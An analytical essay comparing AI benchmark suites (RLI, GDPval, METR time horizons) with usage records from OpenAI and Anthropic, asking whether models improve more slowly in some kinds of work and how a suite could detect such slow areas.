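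Differences in rates of improvement are much harder to find. The July update on RLI describes floor plans that became more accurate and animations that became smoother from one model to the next, but it doesn't break down the completion rate by type of project. There were only 38 successes across 23 categories, too few for such a breakdown to mean much. GDPval's results by occupation also rest on too few tasks, with only five per occupation in the graded set.

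In the large worker-rated study, success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. When Mertens and colleagues compared models from 2025 with older ones, they found similar gains in all but a few of the 22 job families. Across all tasks, the gain was about 0.36 in log-odds.

The strength of this evidence varies by job family. Management has 6,510 ratings. If half of them were of older models, the margin of error on its gain would be about 0.1, so progress at half the usual speed should be detectable. Legal work has 600 ratings and a margin of about 0.32, nearly as large as the average gain. Both margins are somewhat too small because each person rated several answers. Models therefore don't seem to be falling behind at the written side of management, which agent benchmarks largely neglect. There are too few legal ratings to distinguish average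 progress from almost none.

### Who built the suites

OpenAI built GDPval and sells the kind of product it evaluates, so the company has an interest in showing that models are close to experts. The paper also estimates how much time and money models could save. But GDPval ranked a competitor's model first, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. A subtler risk is that OpenAI may train its later models for work that resembles the benchmark. GDPval's experimental automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5, also agreed less well with human experts on the outputs of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human grading instead.

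RLI comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extreme risks from AI, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. The low scores at launch suited Scale AI, which sells ways to find and fix models' weaknesses, and the rapid rise since then suits the Center for AI Safety, which wants governments to take AI seriously. These interests give little reason to doubt the individual verdicts, but they may have more influence on which result is emphasised. The July update says the rise in RLI scores directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing, even though the tools changed between rounds and the index excludes much remote work. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model ranked first, also presented the rise in *Import AI 464* as a significant improvement in AI's ability to automate freelance work.

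MIT FutureTech doesn't sell an AI model, but its study received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, and from a technology company that the paper doesn't name. The researchers disclose unflattering details, including that they had to discard and replace about 43% of the data they first collected because its quality was poor.

### Work that the frames still miss

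A sampling frame can include an occupation but leave out most of its work. In the worker-rated study, models did best in installation and repair, and they scored 68% in construction, farming and healthcare support. These jobs are among the most physical in the economy, but the scores are high because the suite includes only the parts a model can do in writing, such as explaining a procedure. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests testing whether a model could guide a less skilled technician through repairing a broken factory machine, which would be valuable and doesn't yet seem within reach.

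GDPval leaves out care work in a similar way. A nursing professional who worked on it praised its healthcare tasks for requiring clinical accuracy and professional formatting, which are qualities of a document. Calming a frightened patient or noticing that someone looks worse than an hour ago produces nothing that an expert could compare with a model's file.

Managing people is left out for the same reason. A model can write a plan for dealing with an employee who keeps missing deadlines, and an experienced manager can rate the plan. But whether the plan works depends on conversations over the following weeks, what the manager already knows about the employee, and how the rest of the team reacts. RLI excludes team projects, and GDPval excludes communication between people.

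Long projects are only partly missing from these suites. RLI has one that took 450 hours, and GDPval has one that took 605. But a single person completed each of them from a written brief that does not change while the model works. On a project that lasts months, clients change their minds, colleagues leave and early mistakes become hard to undo.

Even the work that a frame covers can go out of date. Most of the RLI projects with known dates are from the five years before its release. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is already shifting, with new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. If clients stop paying for projects that models can do and start commissioning harder ones, scores on the old projects will keep rising, but the share of current freelance work that models can do may rise more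 slowly.

The most direct way to include all this is to give a model a whole business to run. Epoch AI mentions Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, where the agent has to deal with problems that nobody specified in advance. One café can't provide a success rate or a trend, but repeating the experiment with later models could show whether they were improving.

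## AI in actual use: trials, company records and usage data

People already give models a lot of work that no suite contains. Records of this work cover private code, vague requests and tools that break, and nobody has to build the tasks or pay professionals to attempt them. But users choose which tasks to give models, and their choices change as models improve, so the tasks in usage records don't stay fixed as they do in a suite.

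### OpenAI's record of its own research

The most informative usage record on the rate of progress comes from OpenAI, which in September 2026 published success rates for tasks that its research staff had given to coding agents between January and July. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

OpenAI left every task with an uncertain outcome out of its record. Repairing a crashing program usually has a clear outcome, for example, but suggesting a research direction often doesn't. The remaining tasks are real, but they therefore lean somewhat towards work that can be checked, as the suites do. High-level planning was also a minimal part of what the agents produced, so capabilities that improve slowly could be missing from this record too.

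Over the last six months of that record, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update gives success rates for agents working on their own, which is closer to what METR measures. It also uses a revised method, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, so the two sets of figures don't form one continuous series.

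The new series runs from March to October:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

These gains over seven months are equivalent to annual rates of 1.8 and 2.2. The annual rate for METR's suite, with horizons doubling every 110 days, is 2.0. If these figures are taken at face value, agents improved about as fast on OpenAI's real research tasks as on METR's tasks.

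### Naam's reading of the same record

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He puts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, a figure that includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He gives about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show how fast that length is changing.

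Naam's factor of 33 compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with a horizon of roughly nine hours, extrapolated from METR's chart using capability indices. For Google the factor is 41. He is arguing against a common use of such charts. For example, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, as OpenAI's 80% horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolated one.

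The success rates in the table above allow a rough check. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale) and draw METR's curve through them:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same records thus show fast growth in the task length at which success is 50%, and very slow growth in the length at which it is 80%. Success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length. Doubling a task's length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March but by only 0.46 in October. The flatter curve put the 80% length much further below the 50% length, which cancelled most of the improvement at 80%.

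The agents' odds of completing a task of two to four hours nearly tripled, which is a substantial improvement even though Naam may well be right that the 80% horizon hardly grew.

The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the results. Both values in this calculation are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. Results for tasks of a few minutes would give a better estimate, but tasks that short present another problem.

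Some requests in ordinary work are impossible. If one in ten is, an agent must complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual slope, the recorded 80% horizon is then less than half as long as the agent's 80% horizon on tasks that can be done, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only about a fifth. If one request in five is impossible, an agent can reach 80% only by completing all the others. Naam's adjustment is therefore sensible, but its result depends on how many requests one thinks were impossible.

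The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than the evidence that it exists. METR's horizons double about 1.1 times in four months, so even if OpenAI's horizon had not grown at all between June and October, the gap would have widened by a factor of only 2.2. That is about as large as the uncertainty that METR's choice of tasks adds to one model's horizon. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate, because Naam's version of METR's chart ends at four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and the longer values come from index scores.

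### Whose hours count

Part of the factor of 33 may come from differences in how well people knew the code. METR timed professionals who had not seen the code before. OpenAI's researchers work on systems they know well, so a task that takes one of them 16 minutes could take an outsider hours.

Naam acknowledges this and says experts may be up to ten times faster, which still leaves a gap of about threefold. METR's comparison on its own code gave a range of 5 to 18 times. Dividing 33 by those numbers leaves a gap of 1.8 to 6.6 times. At METR's recent pace, real research tasks would then trail the suite by three to ten months instead of eighteen.

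The correction applies only if OpenAI's time estimates describe its own staff. OpenAI describes them as the estimated time that "a human" would take, which could mean either its staff or outsiders. The correction changes the level, but it would change the rate only if the estimates had drifted between March and October or if insiders' advantage varied with task length.

### What staff hand over

OpenAI's staff choose the tasks in its record, and OpenAI says they increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this shift. But among tasks of similar length, staff may still have moved from routine tasks to difficult ones, which would make progress look slower than it was.

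They may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would make the models' progress look faster than it was. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) gives better choices about delegation as a possible reason for the rise, alongside stronger models.

An invented example shows how large both effects could be. Suppose that an agent's success rate on tasks of two to four hours rises from 40% to 70% for routine tasks and from 10% to 30% for difficult ones. The recorded rate depends on the mix:

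| Share of routine tasks | Recorded success in March | In October | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% throughout | 25% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Falls from 80% to 40% | 34% | 46% | 0.5 |
| Rises from 40% to 80% | 22% | 62% | 1.8 |

The agent improves by the same amount in every row, but the recorded gain varies by a factor of more than three.

OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that people always hand over harder work as models improve, which would make the record understate progress. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, OpenAI saw notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Both are among the kinds of work that agents do best. They succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 72% of technical questions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, against 29% when they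 had to build environments for training and evaluating models. If such work took up a larger share of the tasks in each group, success rates would have risen even without better models.

Success rates also differ between broader categories of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. No program can test whether a summary is good, so communication may score well because a classifier accepts a plausible summary more readily than code that doesn't run. Each rate covers the whole period from August to mid-October, so the rates don't show which kind of work improved fastest.

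OpenAI's record suggests that models perform worse on real work than on the task suites, but it is inconclusive about whether they also improve more slowly. The success rates for longer tasks suggest normal speed, the 80% horizon suggests slow progress, and changes in how people delegate work could have produced either result.

### Use grew faster than success

Agent use rose much more steeply than success rates. In October, the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

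These numbers measure adoption. A researcher may run more agents because the agents have become more reliable, or because it has become normal to run four attempts and discard three. EconoTimes adds that part of the rise in value can come from more expensive models and changes in how the agents work. None of this is evidence of slow adoption, at least inside a company that makes the agents, pays for the computing and employs people who like trying them.

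Anthropic's main measure combines adoption and capability in one number. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. This share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Unlike a plain count of successes, the measure weights each task by the time a person would need to do it, but some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

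A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a gain of at least 3.5 in log-odds, several times the pace on any suite. The rise does not measure how fast the models improved, because Claude can lead a task only if someone decides to let it. Once a model is good enough, a team may hand over a whole category of work in a week. The share could also stay flat for months while models improved, if staff saw no reason to change how they worked.

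One would expect agents to lag most in choosing what to research, and their success rates measure almost none of that work. So OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, Infobae reports that the researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

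The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. So one group out of three showed some change, judging by what a few employees remembered. This suggests that the ability may be improving, but not how fast. Several interviewees also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that someone has to review closely.

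### When users help: the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, reports much longer horizons than OpenAI's records do. In its January 2026 edition, success fell to 50% at tasks of about 3.5 hours when businesses' software called the model through its API (the interface for programs), and at tasks of about 19 hours in chat. METR's benchmark horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model of that time, was between the two, at about five hours.

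The most obvious difference between the two is that a person takes part in a chat. Suppose someone divides a 16-hour project into eight two-hour parts, and the model has a 70% chance of getting each part right. Working alone, it would complete all eight only 6% of the time. If the person notices each failure and lets the model try up to three times, each part succeeds 97% of the time and the whole project 80% of the time. The model is no better than before, but the person has supplied the plan and the checking, two things that agents do badly in the harder computer-use tests.

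OpenAI's records suggest that this much help is realistic. If people had stepped in on half of the successes among the longer tasks, the success rate with help would be double the rate without it. Going from 35% to 70% corresponds to about 2.4 doublings of the horizon at METR's usual slope, or a factor of 5.4, which is also the ratio between the two figures in the Economic Index. The match is partly luck, but it shows that users' help could account for the whole difference.

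Users' choices also raise the figures. Someone who gets a contract full of mistakes from a chatbot may never ask for another, so later data contain fewer such failures. People also tend to bring a long task to a chatbot only when they have reason to think it will work, so the long tasks in the record are easier than long tasks in general. Measured success therefore falls more slowly as tasks get longer, which increases the task length at which it reaches 50%. Businesses also filter out failures, since few would keep paying for an automated process that mostly fails.

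Working only from the conversation, Claude estimated each task's success and the time a person would have needed, so a task counts as a success if the user says thank you but finds an error the next day.

A comparison with OpenAI shows how large these effects are. By the rough calculation above, agents there had a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026, shorter than even the API figure published nine months earlier. Models did not get worse in the meantime, but the two companies counted different tasks, judged them differently and may have had different workers in mind when they estimated the hours. For the same reason, Naam's factor of 33 and the 19 hours from chat don't contradict each other, and neither can be taken as the true horizon for real work.

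The Economic Index figures are evidence of what a model and its user can do together. They cover only one period, so they can't be used to tell whether progress is slow or fast. They also include only people who had already adopted the technology.

### METR's trial with developers

In principle, a randomised trial avoids the problem of users choosing which tasks to do with AI. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from projects they knew well, then decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

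This result applies to the models of early 2025. It was good evidence at the time that benchmark scores overstated how useful models were to experts working on large projects they knew well. It reflected the models' capability in that setting more than adoption, because the developers had the tools and used them, although some had little practice with them. Because it was a single measurement, it could not show that usefulness was growing slowly.

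METR repeated the work with newer models, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the February 2026 update. The newer models appear to speed developers up materially, but METR no longer trusts the measured size of the effect, for two reasons, both resulting from the spread of AI.

Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to do that work without AI. If AI halves the time for five of ten two-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of the total time. If the developers withhold three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the saving on the remaining seven is only 14%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data.

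Second, many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and three hours with an agent, and the developer runs three agents side by side. Each task takes 50% longer, but the developer finishes twice as much in a day. A study that times each task separately would record a slowdown.

The change from a slowdown to a speed-up in about a year is consistent with rapid improvement in an area where models had been disappointing. The trial can't measure the size of that improvement because its design worked properly only at the first date. METR is looking at other methods, including automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts. Transcripts are plentiful and easy to collect, but users choose what goes into them, which is the selection problem the trial was meant to solve.

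The early METR trial is also a reason for caution about surveys, because its developers were wrong about the direction of the effect. In one poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. Their preference may be well founded, but they could also be misjudging how much the model helps them.

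### More code, few more releases

Most people care less about the time saved on a task than about the finished result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while the number of published software versions (releases) rose by only 30%.

The slowest-part argument can explain this result without assuming that models are improving slowly at everything except writing code. Suppose that coding used to make up 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while nothing else changed. Releases would then rise by 30%. The remaining 64% of the work would include deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it with users and getting approval.

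That does not explain why the remaining work did not speed up. Models may be bad at it, which would be a limit on capability. Or they may already be able to do much of it while firms keep their old review meetings and release schedules, which would be slow adoption. Much of the additional code may also never have been meant for release, because people try more things and throw them away when code is easy to produce. In that case, comparing the two percentages overstates the bottleneck.

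Developers' habits at OpenAI are a small sign that some related work can move quickly. The company reports fewer posts in a main internal channel for technical support and declining attendance at sessions where several teams helped colleagues with their experiments. One of those teams has stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. But OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and says the overall pace of progress probably won't match its figures for code and experiments.

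The release figures are the evidence from actual use most relevant to economic forecasts, but they are also the least informative about models. Output can lag far behind capability for years while firms reorganise, then catch up quickly even if the models have stopped improving.

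## How to design a suite that would detect slow areas

Usage records and the existing suites are not well suited to detecting areas where models improve slowly. A suite designed for this would have to include those areas, keep its tasks the same for several years, and have enough tasks to tell slow progress from chance. Each requirement costs money, and some conflict with the methods that make benchmarks cheap to run.

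### Start from a list of work

A suite is more likely to include slow areas if its developers draw tasks at random from a sampling frame, such as the tasks in O\*NET or the projects on a freelancing site. METR came close to this conclusion in January, when it said that enlarging its suite had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

Tasks don't have to be drawn in proportion to each domain's share of work, because weights can correct the average, but relying on heavy weights instead of more tasks makes that average less certain. Suppose a domain makes up 40% of all work but supplies only 10 of a suite's 100 tasks because they are expensive to make. Each of those 10 must then count six times as much as each other task, and the weighted average is about as uncertain as one from 50 equally weighted tasks.

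Some work will never fit into a task, but it should stay on the list, with its weight, and its rate of improvement should be marked as unknown. If a suite covers 70% of work and shows 2.5 doublings a year, and the rest improves at anywhere from zero to three doublings a year, the overall rate is between 1.75 and 2.65 doublings a year, or one doubling every 4.5 to 6.9 months. This range is less simple than a single figure, but it accounts for the missing work.

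### How many tasks each domain needs

An average can hide a slow domain, so developers should also publish a trend for each domain. Each trend would rest on fewer tasks. If METR's 228 tasks were divided equally among ten domains, each would have about 23.

To see whether that is enough, suppose a developer has n tasks in one domain, all about as long as a model's time horizon, and the model attempts each once. Its chance of success is then about one half, and the standard error of its success rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.25 / n). With 50 tasks, that is 7.1 percentage points. The average slope on METR's suite is about 0.6 in log-odds per doubling, so one more doubling of the horizon raises a success rate near 50% by about 15 points. Dividing 7.1 by 15 gives a standard error of 0.47 doublings. In general, with slope β,

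standard error of the horizon = 2 / (β · √n) doublings

The change between two models includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 0.67 doublings. A domain with a four-month doubling time gains 3 doublings in a year, and one with an eight-month doubling time gains 1.5. That difference of 1.5 doublings is about 2.2 standard errors.

| Tasks near each model's horizon | Standard error for one model | For the change between two models | Difference between 4 and 8 months after one year | After two years |
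|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 doublings | 1.05 doublings | 1.4 standard errors | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

With 50 tasks, a suite would detect a domain improving at half speed only about 60% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, and with 20 tasks, only about 30% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes nearly 80 tasks, and an 80% chance of distinguishing a doubling time of four months from one of five takes about 480. Waiting a second year helps as much as quadrupling the number of tasks, provided the suite still has tasks near the newer model's horizon.

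These figures rest on several assumptions, and most of them are generous:

- **Every task is independent.** METR's suite has about 230 tasks but only about 80 families of similar ones. If 50 tasks come in ten families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 17 independent tasks. The difference after one year falls to 1.3 standard errors.
- **The slope is known and the same for both models.** This is reasonable in software, where METR found that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen task families better than a separate slope for each. In a new domain, the developer would have to estimate it. With the slope of 0.093 from the worker-rated tasks, the standard error of the change would be 4.3 doublings, so the developer should track log-odds of success there instead of horizons.
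- **The task lengths are right.** Random errors matter little. METR's estimate for a single timed attempt is a typical error of about 2.2 times in either direction, which averages out to 0.16 doublings over 50 tasks. An error that all the long tasks share does not average out.
- **The rate in the other domains is known exactly.** If the developer measures software with 50 tasks as well, the difference between the two domains is only 1.6 standard errors.

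One simplification works in the other direction, because models tend to fail the same tasks. If both models attempt the same tasks, part of the error cancels when they are compared. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa says this makes comparisons between models a bit more precise than the horizons themselves.

Measuring high reliability takes far more tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. A simple calculation gives the same number. If a model passes all 300, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. At the rates METR paid, one human attempt at each of 300 eight-hour tasks would cost $120,000 to $240,000 for just one band in one domain.

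Reporting detailed results also makes a benchmark harder to reuse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) argues that reusability may fall as a benchmark becomes useful for more decisions. Developers can adjust their models to each number they see, and some of the resulting gains may not appear on new tasks from the same population. A suite with many published trends therefore needs a reserve of unpublished tasks for checking those trends.

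### Ranking models or tracking progress

Many people use benchmarks only to find out which model is better, and they can do that without many of the tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied eight agent benchmarks, some of which can cost over $1,000 per run, and proposed keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier attempts passed. The information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is greatest at 50% and zero if everyone passes the task or everyone fails it.

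On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, the rule removed 44 to 70% of the tasks. Rankings from the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.91 with those from the full benchmarks. Using the same number of the hardest tasks instead gave 0.64, because agents can't be ranked on tasks they all fail.

For tracking progress, this rule removes the wrong tasks. Suppose a suite has 50 software tasks of middling difficulty and 50 management tasks that no model can do. The rule keeps only the software tasks, so the reduced suite measures the speed of progress only in software. Updating the selection doesn't help much, because a task enters the middle band only after models have started to solve it.

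Ndzomga says the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability, and recommends full runs at the start, for occasional checks and after big jumps in capability. A suite meant to find slow areas should schedule its full runs by the calendar, because a jump in software capability may be unrelated to capability in management. The extra cost can be modest, because a model that has never solved a task can attempt it once instead of eight times, and get more attempts if it succeeds.

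When no model solves a task, the task may be either hard or broken, so a person should complete each task before it enters the suite. Scores that stay at zero don't show how fast models are improving, so the suite also needs shorter or simpler management tasks that models sometimes complete, or a graded measure of partial success.

Other ways of saving money have a similar problem. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares ways of estimating a full OSWorld score from 32 tasks. The average error was 8.1 percentage points for a method based on the same theory of informative test questions, 5.1 for random draws from each level of difficulty, and 4.4 for the best method. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts most of a new model's scores from a few results and the record of older models. Its typical error fell from 9.2 points with one known result to 2.6 with ten. But such predictions assume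 that the domains keep their old relation to each other, which is the assumption a search for slow areas has to test.

### Choose the suspects in advance

With enough domains, one will look slow by chance. If a developer tests 20 domains at the 5% level and all of them improve equally fast, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ. Someone who looks for slow areas after seeing the results will nearly always find one.

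The remedy is to fix a list of suspected slow areas before any results are known. The evidence so far suggests including work with other people, visual checking of a finished product, projects whose requirements change, and the design of useful research. For each area, the developer would publish the number of tasks, the grading rules, the test dates and the rate that will count as slow, for example fewer than two doublings a year. The tasks can stay secret. The drawback is that the list can't change when a more interesting candidate appears, though the developer can start a second list then.

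The panel needs a comparison group of tasks drawn at random from the frame and run in the same way, because experts' guesses about what is hard for models are unreliable. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI says on its podcast that he designed MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing their code, to be very hard, but that models could do many of the early tasks before it was released. If all the suspects turn out to be easier than expected, the results will show that people are bad at naming slow areas, but not that there are none, because slow areas that nobody suspected can turn up only in the random group.

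Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, suggests something similar on the same podcast. He would pick things that AI obviously can't do and test them every four months or so. With the method already in place, a sudden improvement would be easy to recognise. He also wants some tests, such as Epoch AI's chess puzzles, to stay obscure so that developers don't optimise for them. Progress on such a test is better evidence of general ability, though he admits that a company might happen to train on something similar.

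### Label tasks by the abilities they demand

A slow area might not be a domain but an ability that many domains need, such as keeping track of a plan. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for such abilities. It lists 18 abilities, including planning, working memory and theory of mind, and gives a scale for rating how much of each a task demands. Level 0 means the task doesn't need the ability, level 1 is a demand most adults could meet, and level 5 is one only a small minority could meet.

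They collected test questions from 22 existing benchmarks, and two language models rated what each question demands. They then set a target mix of demand levels to decide how many questions to take from each benchmark. The mix put a weight of 0.7 on the levels that are common in the benchmarks and 0.3 on an even spread over all levels, so that rare, high demands would also appear. No benchmark was to supply more than 10% of the total. The final battery has 19,535 questions.

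The statistical model compares an agent's level on each ability, c, with the task's demand for that ability, D. Success is more likely when c − D is positive, and the lowest values of c − D count most, since a strong memory rarely makes up for an inability to plan. The demand levels come from written descriptions instead of models' scores, so if models improved slowly at planning, their c for planning would rise slowly. Epoch AI's capability index would instead attribute the slow progress to a benchmark's slope. Comparing rates of improvement between abilities is harder, because a step from level 2 to level 3 may be larger for one ability than for another.

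Labelling can also leave abilities out. Prunty and colleagues had to drop two abilities, attention and inhibitory control (resisting distractions and wrong impulses) and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), because the two raters' scores for them were almost unrelated. An office worker needs both on any day with interruptions and promises to keep, so short tests may miss them.

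The team also merged the remaining 16 abilities into eight, because the same questions tended to require several of them at once. No question reached level 5 on any of the eight. Nearly all the questions are text, and the team removed some datasets because a program couldn't score them. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the battery under-represents long-range planning, tool use and perception beyond text, the areas where current systems appear weakest.

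Labelling existing questions can show which abilities a suite neglects, but filling those gaps requires new tasks. Some must demand prospective memory and little else, and some must be at level 5.

### Pay people to grade a random part

People don't have to grade every result. A program can grade all of them while people judge a random sample of both the passes and the failures. Suppose the program passes 60% of 1,000 attempts. People then review 60 of the passes and find 30 usable, and review 40 of the failures and find 4 usable. The estimated share of usable work is

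0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%

with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. At 15 minutes each, judging a tenth of METR's attempts would take about 46 hours per model instead of 456.

The sample must be random, or the reviewers will spend their time on the results that look interesting. A new sample also has to be drawn for every generation of models, since an automated judge can become too lenient on newer ones, as happened with the Remote Labor Index. Graders' standards can drift too, so each batch should include some work from older models, with names and dates removed.

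Existing institutions could do some of the judging. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. It suggests having models try to win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story prize. Such standards are hard to game, but they aren't fixed. If the other entrants also start using AI, a model could improve every year without winning more often.

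### Run the old models again

Any long-running suite will have to change some of its tasks, and the trend is then only as reliable as the link between the old and new versions. In METR's January update, for example, the horizon doubled 4.0 times from one version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's result on the old suite with GPT-5's result on the new one would give 4.7 doublings, which matches neither suite.

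Running the old models on the new tasks avoids this, but METR managed it for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. METR skipped others because they had been far behind the best models of their time. It tested two models on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them.

A developer can prepare for this by testing new tasks on current models long before adding those tasks to the published suite. Including some models with downloadable weights in every round also helps, since no company can withdraw them. Old results matter even more in a slow area, because detecting a small change takes several years of comparable measurements.

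### Where benchmarks could go next

Classic reasoning benchmarks use only text, take experts a few hours at most, are easy to grade, and contain problems that experts solve better than models. Epoch AI thinks new benchmarks must now give up at least one of these four features.

The easiest change is to include tasks that use more than text. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored about 40% in early 2026, though the puzzle seems to take people well under half an hour. Tests like this are easy to grade and could track visual reasoning, which Epoch AI believes is lagging but improving rapidly.

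Longer tasks could include very large software projects, or runs of card games in which a player has to learn from one game to the next. MirrorCode can in principle extend from programs of ten lines to programs of ten million lines, so it could keep measuring progress as models improve. But its specifications are exact and a program checks the result, so it would still measure one of the areas that improve fastest. Unsolved problems have the same limitation. Epoch AI's collection of open mathematics problems includes only those whose solutions a program can verify.

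The most useful change for finding slow areas, and also the most expensive, is to include work that is hard to grade. Burnham expects such benchmarks to look more like case studies and to produce scores more slowly. Testers would also be unable to run a new model from a little-known company immediately, a loss he considers acceptable.
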